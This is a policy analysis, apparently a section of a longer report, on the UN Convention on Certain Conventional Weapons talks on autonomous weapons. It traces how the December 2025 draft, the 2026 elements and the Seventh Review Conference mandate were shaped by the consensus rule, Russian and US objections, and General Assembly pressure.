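The idea that responsibility cannot pass to a machine recurs throughout the process, and its history shows what seven years of talks added. The 2019 principles on human responsibility and the chain of command do not specify what an officer should do.

The draft of December 2025 was far more detailed. It specified that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible. States were to provide interfaces that operators can understand, written instructions, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. They also had to suppress violations and maintain "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents.

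If an autonomous drone hits an ambulance, the 2019 principles establish that a human must answer for it, but they give investigators little help in working out who. With the December draft, investigators could ask whether the operator's screen had been clear, whether anyone had explained the drone's weaknesses to the commander, whether the commander had limited where it could fly, and whether the state had a procedure for investigating the strike.

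The adopted elements keep the statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines and connect it to practical measures on command, targets, time and area. This partly answers Richard Moyes's objection that the 2019 text allowed accountability to be merely formal. A commander who must set those limits makes decisions for which others can reasonably blame or excuse him.

The Group weakened its text on what happens after an incident. In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that he had adjusted two paragraphs to reflect countries' different legal obligations, and had reduced one of them to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". That was probably the paragraph on investigations. The removal of traceability also makes investigations harder. In the ambulance case, without a record of the drone's choices, investigators might be unable to tell an operator's mistake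 from a software fault.

### The result against her requests

The Group did what Nakamitsu had asked of it on 31 August. It reached consensus on a set of elements and sent the Review Conference a substantive report, which it had failed to do in 2023. The result was also more concrete than the guiding principles, which had neither described the weapons nor required human control over them.

The text falls short of her earlier hopes. In October 2025 she had wanted "ambitious elements on concrete regulations", but Austria, one of the governments keenest on a treaty, said the text's level of ambition was "quite below our expectations". In March 2025 she had named humanitarian law, human rights law and ethics. The text centres on humanitarian law, but delegations limited its legal scope to armed conflict, which largely leaves out human rights law, and removed the reference to ethics. The guardrails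 she wanted before the weapons spread are not yet binding.

She called the elements a "solid foundation", but whether they are one depends on the outcome states want. Human Rights Watch considered them sufficient for starting treaty negotiations. Türkiye called them a "solid basis" for further work, but insisted in the same statement that the Group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

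## How the consensus rule shaped the talks and their 2026 result

The CCW takes its decisions by consensus, so Türkiye could have stopped the whole report by objecting. Instead, it let the elements pass and put its reservations on the record. Governments have used the power to block decisions over agendas, speaking rights, mandates and reports. The consensus rule also determined the outcome of the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, where all states settled for "an instrument" although most wanted a treaty.

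### Where one state can stop the work

Because the Group works by consensus, one government can hold up formal talks by objecting to the agenda. Russia did this in March 2022, shortly after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and delegates spent the week in informal meetings where they could exchange views but not take decisions. Formal work resumed in July.

States must confirm the rules of procedure at the start of a meeting, which gives them another chance to object. Russia complains mainly about observers, above all the European Union, which has used its speaking time to condemn the war. In September 2026, at the committee preparing the Review Conference, Russia argued that the rules give observers no automatic right to speak, according to the United Nations transcript. It accepted the rules for that meeting only, on the same condition it had set for the Group in August, and wanted observers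 to keep to their specialist subjects.

Two months later, Russia sought stricter terms for observers at two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war, held on 12 and 13 November, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Russia wanted observers to speak only in one slot at the end of the day, which would end if any state complained of a breach. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States, the United Kingdom and Panama also disliked the terms. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

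The parties also had trouble finding people to chair their meetings. The search for a chairperson in 2025 left the High Contracting Parties with a one-day meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegations skipped the general debate. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, was due to provide the president of the 2026 Review Conference but could not present a candidate. The Western group nominated the Swiss ambassador Julian Thöni on 17 June, five months before the conference opened.

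Disputes over mandates are less visible. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, while Russia, the United States and some other military powers did not. The conference therefore asked the Group only to "elaborate" possible measures, which committed no government to anything specific. Governments used the same verb to avoid deadlock at the 2026 conference.

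A delegation seldom needs to block a report. If it makes clear that it might object, the others remove the passage it opposes to save the rest, so reports are usually weakened. The Group removed most of the substance from its 2023 report this way, and in September 2026 it removed references to predictability and ethics from the elements. Løvold blames the United States and Russia for most of the September changes.

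### What governments wanted before the conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the last year of the Group's mandate. In September 2025, Brazil told the Group on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted to the High Contracting Parties in November lists 44 supporters, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan.

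The number of supporting states passed 70 during the March 2026 session, partly because a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation behind Reaching Critical Will. By August, 66 of the supporters were High Contracting Parties, according to a briefing by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). That was slightly more than half of the 128 parties. These states had agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on the basis of a particular text, but not all of them had insisted that the instrument be binding.

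At the preparatory committee in September, delegations told each other what they wanted from the next mandate. The United Nations transcript shows how far apart they were:

- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It wanted the Group to "remain a forum for discussions" and each state to choose its own methods of human control.
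- The United States asked for several years, more meeting time and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to tell each other voluntarily how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons.
- India wanted the Group to continue its deliberations and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate".
- Austria, South Africa and Panama wanted to negotiate. Austria said "another deliberative mandate" would not solve anything, and Panama proposed cutting the Group to five days a year if it was only going to repeat itself.

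France and Switzerland took intermediate positions. France said the mandate could be for negotiations but offered to work towards any version that everyone could accept. Switzerland wanted a treaty and was open to combining binding and political commitments. Their flexibility made an agreement more likely but gave opponents of a treaty less reason to change their position.

Nakamitsu opened that committee with a video message that was more direct than her remarks to the Group the week before. She cited the joint appeal in which Guterres and the president of the ICRC said the Review Conference offered "the clearest path available" for a decision to negotiate a legally binding instrument, and added, "I urge you to seize this opportunity." She had not mentioned a binding instrument to the Group in August, perhaps because the Group had to keep to its mandate, whereas the committee was preparing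 for the conference that could change it.

She also asked delegates to settle their procedural disputes so that the conference could concentrate on substance. She called for "ambition and a sense of urgency" but did not directly complain about the pace or criticise the consensus rule. She said the Convention's strength had always rested on states' willingness to bridge their differences.

### The American case and the seven states' reply

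The United States set out its position in a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It considered a non-binding document best because states could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

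The United States had made some of these arguments before. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument, and pointed to basic disagreements in the Group. According to the magazine, the United States feared that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it. By September 2026 the point about basic disagreements was weaker, since the United States itself was praising the Group for agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. The points about speed and flexibility still had some force, because a protocol takes years to come into effect and amending one requires another negotiation.

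Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied with their own working paper on 13 November. They wanted the Group to negotiate a protocol within a year, with 25 meeting days in 2027. They thought the open questions belonged in the negotiation and that another round of general discussion would not resolve them. Their paper does not remove the American worry that technology will develop faster than the law. But a government that finds a non-binding document inconvenient can ignore it without breaking any obligation.

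A third proposal, which became the focus of the conference, also called for a protocol but gave the Group until 2028.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged states to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). The same day, Russia blocked the agenda over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported.

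States never resolved that dispute. According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted version, the final document (CCW/CONF.VII/11) records that they adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure. They could not formally review how the Convention and its protocols were operating, which is the main purpose of a review conference. They also dropped the opening part of the final declaration. The document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons.

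Delegations reached a decision on autonomous weapons despite the missing agenda because they carried on in closed meetings. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign has an interest in reporting a high number, but The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, also says that a majority arrived in favour of one.

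Løvold followed the draft mandate as delegations weakened it. By Thursday evening, they had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the operative parts of the proposal for a protocol by 2028. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room seemed able to explain. The supporters of a treaty then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and later gave up the presumption.

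At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer included a promise of a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

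Løvold works for an organisation that promotes a treaty, and some of his account comes from what delegates told him in the corridors. Thöni, the conference president, confirmed the central point to AFP, saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

日本時事新聞 dates the adoption to 20 November, the last scheduled day, while Løvold and AFP place the agreement on Saturday 21 November. Delegates were still arguing over the verb after two in the morning, so they reached the decision on the 21st. The conference may have stopped the clock, as the Group did in September.

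| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the Eighth Review Conference in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of the Parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of the Parties | 15 a year |
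| Adopted mandate | Instrument, legal nature left open | Report to the 2028 meeting of the Parties | 10 a year |

The adopted deadline matches the proposal for a protocol by 2028, and the number of meeting days matches the American proposal. Neither side won on the legal question. The Group must examine how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, the Group must then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the Parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

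This is some progress on the 2023 mandate, which only required the Group to collect elements for an instrument. The Group now has to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation.

In her closing remark, Nakamitsu said the path to a binding instrument "is still open". This is accurate, since the Group may recommend a protocol. But any state in the Group can block the recommendation, and any High Contracting Party can then block the protocol itself, so Russia or the United States can stop it at either stage.

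The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to start negotiating immediately, and called the result a missed opportunity. But it saw a strong signal in the overwhelming number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it failed "to chart a clear path towards a legally binding instrument". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found the outcome disappointing because the technology was "racing ahead".

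### The argument over consensus

Defenders of the consensus rule usually argue that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. South Korea told the preparatory committee that rules would be practical and effective only if all the major states took part. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, still warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, because competing forums would deepen the divisions.

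Japan has a practical reason to agree. In a 2024 submission to the UN, its government said it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones and wanted every country with advanced technology to help make them. 日本時事新聞 argues that if Japan joined a protocol that Russia, China and North Korea rejected, it would restrict its own forces while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated.

However, consensus would not solve that problem either, because Russia could allow a protocol to pass and then decline to join it. The rule secures only the major powers' presence during the drafting. Their presence has some value, because armed forces are more likely to follow a text that their own lawyers helped to write. The United States and Russia both accepted the September elements, including the paragraphs on control and human judgement.

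Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Any state can then gain "disproportionate leverage", she writes, by withholding its consent. The November agenda dispute fits her description, because Russia used a conference on weapons law to bargain over how often the EU could criticise its war in Ukraine.

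Treaty supporters can also use the veto to block a weak text, and the United States did not get the explicitly non-binding document it had asked for. But treaty supporters lose more when talks fail. Without an agreement there are no new rules, which is roughly what Russia wants, while Austria gets none of the rules it wants. Treaty supporters therefore have more reason to compromise, and on 21 November they made most of the concessions.

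Some critics therefore want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others before the conference to prepare a "parallel process", modelled on the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Løvold reached the same conclusion afterwards. Governments negotiated both of those treaties outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way would probably also start without those three countries.

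### The General Assembly route

A majority in the UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of a few states. The Assembly also includes the roughly one-third of UN members that have not joined the CCW and have no vote in Geneva.

The General Assembly has used this route to put pressure on the Geneva talks. At its request, Guterres published a report in July 2024, which WFUNA (2025), the federation of UN support associations, reproduces in a study guide for student delegates. The 179-page report covers definitions, dangers, possible benefits and the state of the talks. It drew on submissions from governments, which also let countries outside the Group record their positions.

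The UN General Assembly then called informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to states outside the CCW. UNODA supported the consultations, which had no power to negotiate. Later that year, in resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the High Contracting Parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

The next draft resolution went further and called on them to start negotiating an instrument. The First Committee adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, 日本時事新聞 reported. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The vote is strong evidence that most governments wanted to negotiate, but weaker evidence that they wanted a treaty, since the resolution called only for an "instrument". Three weeks later, the campaigners counted 98 states backing a binding instrument, far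 fewer than had voted for the resolution, although fewer countries attend the CCW.

The resolution also sent the matter back to the CCW in Geneva. All the countries that voted against the resolution except North Korea belong to the CCW, where any one of them can block what 163 governments had just asked for.

The Assembly could instead start treaty negotiations itself and adopt the result by vote. It did something similar in 2013, when it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text at a UN conference. The sponsors of the October resolution had not asked the Assembly to start negotiations.
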